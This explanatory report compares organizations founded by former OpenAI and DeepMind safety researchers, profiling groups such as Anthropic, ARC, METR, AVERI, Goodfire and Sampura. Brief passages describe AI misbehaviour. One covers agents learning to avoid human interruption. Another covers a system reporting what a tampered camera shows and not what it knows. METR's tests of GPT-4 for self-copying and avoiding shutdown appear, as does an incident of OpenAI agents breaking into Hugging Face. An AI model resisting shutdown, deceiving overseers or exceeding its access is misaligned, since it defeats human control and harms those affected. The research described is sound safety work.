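# Why DeepMind's safety researchers founded fewer new organizations than OpenAI's

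## Who is being compared, and what counts as founding an organization?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its labs, in 2023. Both companies have long employed people to work on AI safety, which means keeping advanced systems from doing serious harm. Much of this work is on alignment, or making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. People who did this work at OpenAI later founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, as well as the Alignment Research Center, Safe Superintelligence and several nonprofits. People who did the same work at DeepMind founded few organizations before 2026, when at least two appeared within months. Nobody seems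 to have published a study of this difference.

The apparent size of the difference depends on who counts as having worked on safety. This is hard to settle because neither company kept those people in one team for long.

### DeepMind's safety teams

DeepMind has had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can) since 2016. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but could not establish when the group had started. Some of the early work had outside partners. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) describes a project by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on agents that learn by collecting reward. If an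 interruption reduces such an agent's reward, the agent may learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to let people interrupt an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

By 2022 the technical safety researchers worked in two teams in London. The Alignment team looked for approaches by running many small projects at once, some of them purely conceptual. The Scalable Alignment team ran fewer, larger projects and tried to make the promising approaches work on the biggest language models. One such approach was to have a model criticize its own answers so that a human judge could spot the errors.

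Those teams later became one. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described the AGI Safety and Alignment team as the company's main group for technical work on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Part of the team did alignment research, including interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). The rest, called Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the framework that sets out how Google should respond to them. The team was part of a larger safety organization led by Anca Dragan, which also had groups for safety training of Google's current Gemini models and for alignment with a range of values and viewpoints.

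The boundary of the safety team has since become less clear. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that Frontier Safety now involves a huge number of teams across Google, and that their own researchers spend more of their effort getting safety measures into products. An engineer elsewhere in Google could now be doing work that was done mostly by the safety team in early 2024.

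DeepMind's ethics and responsibility staff have a separate history. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that DeepMind had launched an eight-person unit under Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. DeepMind also built a governance research team under Allan Dafoe. By 2024, Shah and colleagues were describing the company's Ethics and Responsibility teams as collaborators rather than part of their own organization.

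According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google decided to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, closer to the company's lobbying. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The article calls the group a "responsibility team" while its headline calls it a "safety team", which is typical of how loosely people use these words.

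### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI reorganized its safety groups more often. Dario Amodei led an early AI safety team before he became vice president of research. By the end of 2020, several parts of the company did safety work. Paul Christiano led the seven-person Reflection team, Chris Olah led interpretability research, and Jack Clark directed policy. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, oversaw the safety and policy teams as a vice president.

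*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the Reflection team's 2020 paper, gives a fair idea of what official alignment research then meant. The researchers started with a language model trained to summarize Reddit posts. They showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. This is alignment in a plain sense, since the model learns from people's preferences as well as from examples of text. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

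At the turn of 2021 a group of employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. OpenAI later renamed the Reflection team the Alignment team and hired Jan Leike, who had earlier worked in DeepMind's safety group, to lead it. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work on keeping AI systems under human control when they are much more capable than people. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. It lasted less than a year, and by May 2024 *Anthropic in the Arena* (Renbarger, 2024) was discussing its dissolution.

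OpenAI created a team with a similar name in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's task as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. This is quite different from technical alignment research. OpenAI later disbanded this team too and moved its seven members to other teams.

### Who was "safety" at OpenAI?

Safety staff, defined narrowly, are people who belonged to a team whose official task was the safety or alignment of advanced AI. A broader definition adds policy staff, leaders and researchers who worked substantially on safety or who gave safety as their reason for leaving.

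The choice makes a large difference mainly for the founders of Anthropic, and people have argued about it for years. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton called it a misconception that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Hilton worked at OpenAI at the time, and its chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed a draft. He pointed out that of the seven people on the Reflection team at the end of 2020, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic.

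A commenter on his post made a stronger claim, that Dario Amodei was the only person from the one team officially working on safety who went directly to Anthropic. This is wrong, because Amodei was vice president of research when he left, not a member of the Reflection team, although he had co-written the summarization paper. Reflection was also not the only team whose work could be called safety. Hilton had explicitly set aside interpretability, which was led by Olah, who became a founder of Anthropic. Howie Lempel, who posted a long reply listing departures from OpenAI, also found that Tom Henighan, who seems to have been on a safety team there, left for Anthropic. Lempel warned that he had no inside view of OpenAI and had relied on LinkedIn profiles, so Henighan's case is a probable one.

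Hilton's more careful statement stands. Lempel accepted it as literally true but objected that it ignored seniority and people in other roles. Hilton added a note that it was not a complete picture of the split. In March 2026 he also warned that many claims in the post no longer hold true of OpenAI, and that the company's leadership has a strong tendency to mislead. These warnings are a good reason not to use the post as a guide to OpenAI today, but they do little to undermine a headcount of seven people in 2020.

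The table shows where Anthropic's seven founders stood, based on Lempel's list, Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) and The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*.

| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Safety staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; earlier, team lead for AI safety | Narrow sense, through the earlier job |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research | Narrow sense, if interpretability counts |
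| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Broad sense |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Broad sense |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of the language model GPT-3 | Broad sense, by reason for leaving |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling laws (how models improve with size and data) | Broad sense, by reason for leaving |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant, also on scaling laws | Broad sense, by reason for leaving |

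Interpretability has to count as safety research, because DeepMind places its own interpretability researchers in its AGI safety team, and the same work should be classified the same way at both companies. Two of Anthropic's seven founders then pass the narrow test. A stricter test that required membership of the Reflection team at the end of 2020 would exclude all seven, which would remove Anthropic from the comparison.

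All seven founders count as safety researchers in the broad sense, but three of them do so only because of why they left. Observer reported that Dario Amodei left with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety, but this is a journalist's one-line summary of seven people's reasons, written almost five years later. The founders are often described as having led safety and policy at OpenAI, which fits some of them well. Critics of that description point out that Amodei also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the most important advances in AI capabilities. His career does not divide neatly into safety and capabilities.

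An outsider can check the narrow definition. Someone who founds a company known for safety has good reason to remember their old job as safety work, and a team list gives some protection against that bias. But a team's official name does not show what its members worked on. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that "alignment research" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to mean work that boosted capabilities, though many alignment researchers would reject that claim. The narrow definition also leaves out people who took engineering jobs because they cared about safety, and accounts of the Anthropic split suggest that OpenAI had a good number of them.

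The broad definition includes those people, though probably not evenly. The public learns why somebody left when that person says so, and founders give more interviews than engineers who quietly move to another employer. A DeepMind engineer who worried about safety but stayed leaves no public record of that worry. The broad definition is therefore likely to count more "safety people" at OpenAI, whose departures were more public. It still should not include everyone who ever worked there. Hilton's impression, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of OpenAI's employees would have named existential risk from AI as their top reason for joining.

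The same sense has to apply to both companies. If Clark counts because he directed policy at OpenAI, then DeepMind's governance researchers, its ethics unit and the 90 or so people on its responsibility team count too. This gives DeepMind more potential founders, so its short list of organizations looks even shorter relative to their number. The narrow sense does roughly the reverse, since it limits DeepMind's pool to its technical safety teams and excludes most of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI's side. A finding that holds in both senses is much stronger than one that depends on a particular definition. In either sense, anyone who did safety work at the laboratory at any time qualifies, even if their last job there was different.

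### Founders, organizations and mixed careers

A founder is someone the organization itself names as a founder or as a member of the founding team. Early employees do not count, however early they joined. The rule relies on the organization's account because press usage can be inconsistent, as it is for Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) introduces him as a co-founder but later refers to "all seven co-founders", a group that does not include him in Anthropic's own papers. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic put seven people into the body that will hold its founders' voting power. Mann is not one of them, although the company acknowledges that he is "often referred to as a co-founder". He therefore counts as an early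 employee, which does not change the number of organizations.

The comparison counts organizations, so Anthropic counts once rather than once for each of its seven founders. An organization counts toward a laboratory if at least one founder came from that laboratory's safety staff. Companies, nonprofits and independent institutes all qualify if they work on AI. They need not work only on safety, because that rule would exclude Anthropic, which sells AI models. Government bodies do not qualify. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has hired researchers from the large laboratories, but the British government founded it.

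The founders must also have left the laboratory fairly recently for the new organization to count as a spin-off, though there is no natural cut-off. Someone who leaves, spends six years at a university and then starts a nonprofit is a doubtful case, and any count that includes such a person should give the dates.

Some researchers worked at both laboratories. By default, an organization is credited to whichever of the two its founder left last. Leike went from DeepMind's safety group to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, which he joined after its founding, so he does not count as a founder for either laboratory. Had he started his own organization in 2024, it would have counted for OpenAI. The rule is only a convention and does not reflect where a founder learned the most, so a fair test of the gap also has to try crediting the earlier laboratory.

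Work at Google Brain before the 2023 merger does not count as work at DeepMind, because Brain was then a separate laboratory, mostly in California. Applying today's company name to those earlier jobs could make Anthropic look like a partial DeepMind spin-off, with as many as three founders who had worked there. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* records that Olah spent three years at Google Brain before OpenAI, and Observer notes that Dario Amodei had been a senior research scientist at Google. Mint also places Tom Brown at "Google DeepMind" between two periods at OpenAI, but The Week says he started his career at DeepMind. Since Brain is now part of Google DeepMind, the label may well refer to Brain.

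## Which organizations did former OpenAI safety staff found?

Former OpenAI safety staff founded at least six organizations between 2021 and January 2026, if staff who worked on governance and policy are included. Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR and Safe Superintelligence each had a founder who had worked on one of OpenAI's official safety teams. The founders of the AI Futures Project and AVERI had worked on governance and policy instead. Thinking Machines Lab is a borderline seventh.

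| Organization | Year | Founders | Their roles at OpenAI | Legal form | Purpose | Present scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | Research, safety, policy and engineering | Public benefit corporation with listed shares | Build advanced AI responsibly | About $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026 |
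| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano | Head of the Reflection team | Nonprofit | Theoretical research on alignment | Small research group |
| METR | 2023 | Beth Barnes | Alignment researcher | Nonprofit | Test whether AI systems could escape human control | Examines models from the largest developers |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy, Daniel Gross | Sutskever: chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment. Levy: researcher. Gross: none | Private company | Build a safe superintelligence | Over 50 staff, $7–8 billion raised |
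| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Nonprofit | Forecast the course of AI | Small research group |
| AVERI | 2026 | Miles Brundage | Policy researcher and adviser on AGI | Nonprofit | Promote outside audits of AI companies | $7.5 million raised at launch, budget for 14 staff |
| Thinking Machines Lab (borderline) | 2025 | Mira Murati and colleagues | Murati: chief technology officer | Private company | Build AI that extends human will and judgement | Raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation |

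### Anthropic

Anthropic is by far the largest of these organizations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* dates the founders' exit from OpenAI to 2020, while newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* dates it to 2021. Both dates are defensible because the founders left one by one over the winter of 2020–21.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated purpose, to benefit humanity through responsible AI, against the financial interests of shareholders. It trains some of the most capable AI models in the world, sells access to them under the name Claude, and does safety research. When the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, Dario Amodei promised to take as long over training and releasing models as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to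 compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic's prospectus, issued a few weeks earlier, had played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's seven founders have all stayed so far, and they still run the company. Through a jointly owned firm, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. As Thezvi reads it, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust will have real control only once enough founders have left. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable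 Catastrophic AI Incident*, the special share lapses after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint firm for 90 days in a row.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and other claims on shares. The first trade was at $111.50. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year and commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. The prospectus also gives revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months, which implies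 a staff in the thousands.

Anthropic is the most successful company founded by former OpenAI staff. Google, which owns DeepMind, held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, as did Amazon.

These sums make it hard to compare the two laboratories by how much money their alumni's organizations have raised or are worth, because Anthropic dominates the totals. Counting organizations instead underweights Anthropic, by treating it the same as a nonprofit with a dozen staff. The count is still the better measure of how often people founded organizations, but it doesn't measure how important those organizations became.

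### The Alignment Research Center and METR

Paul Christiano is the clearest example of a founder from OpenAI's safety staff. He led the Reflection team, which did the company's official alignment research, until he left at the start of 2021. That year he founded ARC, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Many of his colleagues went to Anthropic instead, so that winter's departures produced two organizations with quite different plans.

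ARC worked on theory rather than trying to build large models. It started with a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and people check on it through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to tell them what the camera shows. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report what it knows, even when people have no way to check. This is a hard mathematical problem with no obvious product, so a nonprofit suited it well.

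METR began inside ARC. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, joined ARC and set up a group to test what the newest models could do. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group tested whether the model could gather money and computing resources, copy itself to other machines and avoid being shut down, and concluded that it could not yet do so effectively. This work needed engineers, access to unreleased models and good relations with AI companies, while the rest of ARC's work mostly needed time to think. At the end of 2023, the group became a separate nonprofit under Barnes, called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

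By the rules, METR counts separately from ARC because it has its own leader, staff and purpose, and Barnes is herself a former OpenAI safety researcher. But it developed with ARC's help, and its creation was partly a reorganization of something that already existed. Counting the two as one founding reduces the total from six organizations to five, and from four to three in the narrow sense.

METR now examines OpenAI, the company Barnes left. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organization, look at its internal records of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had just dismissed, feared the company would use the dismissals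 as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR's usefulness depends heavily on access that OpenAI and its competitors can withdraw.

### The departures of 2024

The next large wave of departures came three years later. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained by August 2024. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team by then. Kokotajlo thought people had given up individually, without coordinating their exits, whereas the Anthropic group had left to start a company together.

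Ilya Sutskever, who had led Superalignment with Jan Leike, left in May 2024. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had run AI projects at Apple. Superintelligence means AI more capable than people at nearly everything. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the founders as saying that safe superintelligence was their "mission, our name, and our entire product road map". They opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and promised that short-term commercial pressure would not affect the work. They did not say how a company with investors would manage this, or whether it would limit those investors' profits, as OpenAI had once done.

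Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia then invested $5 billion. Singh puts the total raised at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion and the staff at just over 50. By either total, the company has raised well over $100 million per employee. Gross has since left for Meta.

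It is much less clear what Safe Superintelligence has done with the money. In *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, Dina (2026) described it in July 2026 as a lab with no product that planned to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The company says it will build superintelligence safely, but sceptics could reasonably call it a competitor to OpenAI rather than a safety organization. It counts here because Sutskever had jointly run an official safety team at OpenAI until a month before the company's founding, and because the comparison includes companies that build AI as well as those that study its risks.

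Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and left in April 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company that uses its own systems to speed up its research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. The scenario has two endings, and in one the AI kills nearly everyone. The team wrote it as a dated story to force themselves to say what they thought would happen and when, which also let critics check the predictions as the dates passed.

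### AVERI

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, researching policy and advising the company on how to prepare for AGI. He left in October 2024 and launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its premise is that AI companies should not be the only judges of their own models' safety. Companies already hire outsiders to test their models, but they decide whom to hire, what the testers may see and what to publish. Brundage told Kahn that he learned this while working at OpenAI (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

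AVERI wants to work out what a good audit would involve and persuade others to demand one, but it does not intend to carry out audits itself. Brundage suggested to Kahn that demand could come from insurers, investors or large companies that buy AI models, as well as from governments. He expected accounting and testing firms to do much of the auditing, perhaps with help from start-ups.

Along with the launch, Brundage and more than 30 researchers published a paper that sets out four levels of assurance. At Level 1, outsiders run some tests with limited access, roughly as happens now. Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other and need to know what each other's companies are doing. Auditors may be scarce even at the lower levels, because the work requires people who understand both AI and auditing, and the companies they would audit can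 often pay them more.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety nonprofits, and some current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic's stock-market listing raised more than 6,000 times AVERI's goal.

Brundage founded AVERI about 15 months after leaving OpenAI, while Sutskever took about a month to start his company. The gap is still short enough to call AVERI a spin-off, and the institute's purpose comes directly from what Brundage saw at OpenAI. A one-year cut-off would exclude AVERI and would oddly penalize founders who first took time to write and raise money.

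### Thinking Machines Lab and the lists of alumni start-ups

Lists of companies founded by former OpenAI employees give little help with this question. daily.dev's *The OpenAI mafia*, which summarizes one such list by the technology site TechCrunch, includes 18 start-ups. Only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were clearly founded by former safety staff. Most of the others have no connection to AI safety. Perplexity makes a search engine, Pilot does bookkeeping for small companies, and Living Carbon engineers trees. The list also includes Stem AI, whose founder, Emmett Shear, was OpenAI's interim chief executive for about three days in November 2023. He later took up alignment research, but his role at OpenAI was not a safety job.

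The same list covers only start-ups, so it leaves out ARC, METR, the AI Futures Project and AVERI, four nonprofits that belong in this report. It also includes 15 or 16 organizations that do not belong here, and it lists John Schulman with the Amodeis as a founder of Anthropic. Schulman was a founder of OpenAI and stayed there until August 2024, when he joined Anthropic as an employee.

Thinking Machines Lab is the only company on the list that is hard to classify. Mira Murati, who launched it in February 2025, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer and was not on the safety staff. But her founding team included Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems group, and Schulman, who had worked on alignment and appears in Goldman's list of departing AGI safety researchers. Read literally, the rules require only one founder from the safety staff, so the company qualifies.

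There are two arguments against including Thinking Machines Lab. Singh and the TechCrunch list both name only Murati as founder, so Weng and Schulman may be better described as senior early employees. The company also gives no sign that it was founded for safety reasons. Singh describes its aim as AI that extends human will and judgement, and its first product, Tinker, lets developers adapt AI models to their own needs. Neither argument is decisive, since Anthropic also sells products and three of its founders count only because of why they left. Including Thinking Machines Lab brings the total in the broad sense to seven organizations, but the same standard should then apply to companies with a former DeepMind safety researcher somewhere in the founding team.

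Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment firm, Situational Awareness, is another marginal case. OpenAI dismissed him from the Superalignment team in April 2024. He then wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on how soon AGI might arrive, before starting the firm. This count excludes it because it makes money by betting on how AI will affect the economy and does not build, test or study AI systems as the other organizations do.

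### Where the others went

Most people who left OpenAI's safety staff did not found organizations. Goldman named Kokotajlo and ten others who had left by August 2024, including Sutskever and Leike. Of those eleven, only Sutskever and Kokotajlo founded organizations that year.

More of them joined Anthropic than any other organization. Leike went there within weeks of resigning and led a team that continued the kind of work Superalignment had done. Schulman followed in August and later moved to Thinking Machines Lab. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato and Todor Markov, all on Goldman's list, also went to Anthropic. By the end of 2024, a good part of the research programme that OpenAI had announced in 2023 was therefore going on at a competitor, with some of the same people working on it.

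Others went to nonprofits. Jacob Hilton, who argued in 2022 that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had not gone to Anthropic, later moved to ARC and rejoined his former colleague Christiano's research programme. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy, went to the Institute for Law & AI, and Rosie Campbell went to Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. A few people, including Christiano, took government posts.

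Independent writing was the other common choice. Steven Adler, who had tested models for dangerous capabilities, began a newsletter about AI safety. Richard Ngo left in late 2024 to do independent research. He had been on DeepMind's safety team before he joined OpenAI, so an organization he founded would have been hard to attribute to either lab alone. Brundage also wrote independently before he launched AVERI, and others in this group may found organizations later.

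People who left OpenAI later often joined organizations that earlier leavers had founded, above all Anthropic, which probably reduced the number of new ones. In 2020, someone leaving OpenAI to do safety research on very large models had few places to go, because only a handful of companies could afford to train them. By 2024 the same person could join Anthropic, keep working with old colleagues and earn a good salary. Those who founded organizations from 2024 onwards mostly wanted to do work that Anthropic was not set up for, such as publishing forecasts or designing audits of the whole industry. Sutskever was the exception. He founded a rival laboratory and raised a billion dollars for it in four months, which few other researchers could have done.

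This also means that the six organizations founded by former OpenAI staff did not arise independently. Three of them trace back, directly or indirectly, to departures in one unusual winter. METR came out of ARC, and Anthropic's success must have made investors more willing to back another company founded by people from OpenAI.

The staff who left most recently have had little time to found anything. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all from teams that worked on safety and alignment. They said the company had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. If any of them founds an organization but takes as long as Brundage did, it will not appear until 2028.

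## Which organizations did former DeepMind safety staff found, and where did the others go?

Former DeepMind safety staff founded at least four organizations: Goodfire and Mantic in 2024, and Sampura Research and Resolution in 2026. Goodfire, Sampura and Resolution each had a founder who had worked on one of DeepMind's technical safety teams. Mantic's founder had worked on governance and on testing models, so Mantic counts only in the broad sense of "safety staff". Former OpenAI staff had already founded Anthropic, ARC and METR before 2024.

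| Organization | Year | Founders | Their roles at DeepMind | Legal form | Purpose | Present scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2024 | Eric Ho, Tom McGrath, Dan Balsam | McGrath: founder of the mechanistic interpretability team. Ho and Balsam: none | Public benefit corporation | Build tools to understand and edit AI models | $57 million raised in its first two rounds |
| Mantic | 2024 | Toby Shevlane, Ben Day | Shevlane: research scientist on evaluation, safety and governance. Day: none known | Private company | Forecast world events with AI | $29 million raised |
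| Sampura Research | 2026 | Rishub Jain, Joshua Jacob | Jain: member of the safety team from 2023, later elsewhere in the company. Jacob: not a known member of the safety team | Nonprofit | Combine people and AI to oversee AI | Two founders, $10.7 million including pledges |
| Resolution | 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and five others | Irving: leader of alignment and language-model teams. Others: none known | Nonprofit | Find stronger reasons to trust that advanced AI will be safe | Grant of up to $160 million, plans for 40–80 staff |

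### Goodfire

Tom McGrath is the earliest clear case of a founder from DeepMind's safety staff. He worked there from 2019 to late 2023 and started its team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps behind a model's answers. MATS's *Thomas McGrath* lists his projects at DeepMind, including research on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, and on the "Hydra effect" in language models. Researchers often disable one layer of a model to see what it does. In the Hydra effect, another layer may partly take over the disabled layer's work, which reduces the visible damage and leads researchers to underestimate what the disabled layer did.

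McGrath's co-founders came from the start-up world. Eric Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company, and Dan Balsam had been its first engineer. According to Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, the three wanted to sell developers tools to look inside a model and change its behaviour directly, which could save them the expense of retraining it. Goodfire is in San Francisco, while DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Goodfire later raised another $50 million and began working with scientists as well as software developers. The Arc Institute, a biology research organization, has used Goodfire's methods to look for biological concepts inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

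McGrath counts as safety staff in the narrow sense because interpretability counts as safety work. He could be described as a scientist who was curious about neural networks, and his research on a chess program as far removed from preventing catastrophe, but the same could be said of much of Chris Olah's work at OpenAI, and Olah is counted. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that interviewed McGrath and Balsam, introduced McGrath as having a background in AI safety research at DeepMind. Goodfire also started within a year of his departure, which makes it a clearer example of a spin-off than several of the organizations on OpenAI's list.

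### Mantic

Toby Shevlane wrote his doctorate at Oxford on how AI developers decide whether to release their models. He then spent two and a half years as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. According to his profile on Founder Lodge, a start-up directory, he worked there on safety, governance, long-term strategy and the evaluation of language models. His role was much like those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage at OpenAI.

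Shevlane founded Mantic in London in 2024 with Ben Day, who has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning. The company stayed out of public view until August 2025, when Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported its first $4 million of funding. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) traces the idea to Shevlane's old job, where he needed help predicting world events that mattered for AI.

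Mantic takes the best models from other companies and adapts them to forecasting. It asks its system about past events, grades the answers and uses the grades to improve the system. In summer 2026 it entered the Metaculus Cup, an online tournament in which people and AI systems give probabilities for political, economic and cultural events, and it beat every human contestant and all but one of the other AI entrants. Shevlane thinks it did well partly because it didn't follow the crowd. Early in the tournament, for example, it gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election when the consensus was about 30%, and he won. That case alone is weak evidence, since Mantic's forecast still had him more likely to lose than win, but the tournament score covers many questions.

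One of Mantic's investors told CNA that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for its forecasts, which makes it an odd match for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting nonprofit. This report counts Mantic but not Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment firm because Mantic builds AI systems, even if some of its customers use them to make bets. A reader who wants to count only organizations that exist to make AI safer would exclude Mantic, but would then also have to consider whether Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic qualify.

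### Sampura Research

Rishub Jain took longer to leave DeepMind. According to NDTV Profit, he worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, before joining the safety team in 2023. He became interested in how people and AI systems could work together to check another AI's output. This is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that produce work too difficult or too plentiful for people to check without help.

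Jain and a group of DeepMind colleagues published a paper on the question in 2024. They found that oversight by people and AI together caught more problems than oversight by AI alone, but the advantage was fairly small. Some of the team found this discouraging. Jain thought they had only begun to explore the question, but his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. He continued the research in his own time and paid for some of the computing himself. In May 2026 he left DeepMind.

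He first considered becoming an independent researcher and mentoring younger people. When he asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his expenses, it encouraged him to come back with a bigger plan. That plan became Sampura, which he started with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. Sampura is hiring its first technical staff in London.

Sampura's first project is to build better judges. A judge evaluates what an AI system did, in a conversation or over a long series of actions, and decides whether the work was correct and whether it was what people wanted. The judge can be a person, another AI model or a combination of the two. Most researchers now use AI judges because these are cheap and fast, and because they expect people to add less and less as AI improves. Jain and Jacob think people will still have useful strengths for many years. A combined judge might, for example,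 let an AI model decide the easy cases and ask a person when the model is unsure. Jain and Jacob plan a public leaderboard that compares combined judges with people alone and AI alone, and later want AI companies to use the best judges in training and monitoring.

The leaderboard will need a set of right answers, which will be hard to write for some of the most important cases. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot has made someone too dependent on it, whereas they can agree on whether a computer program works. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects more broadly that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. She thinks it should test AI for particular uses, as regulators test a drug for a particular illness and dose. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI. In that case Sampura will have shown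 that its main idea was wrong, which would still be useful to know.

Jain counts as safety staff in the narrow sense, although he had left the safety team by then. A stricter rule based only on a founder's last job would exclude him, which would be a poor choice because he left the team to do more of one kind of safety research than it did.

### Resolution

Resolution is the most ambitious of the four organizations. Geoffrey Irving leads its research, and 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, calls him Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist. He worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and then DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment team, before becoming chief scientist of UK AISI. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the Reflection team's summaries.

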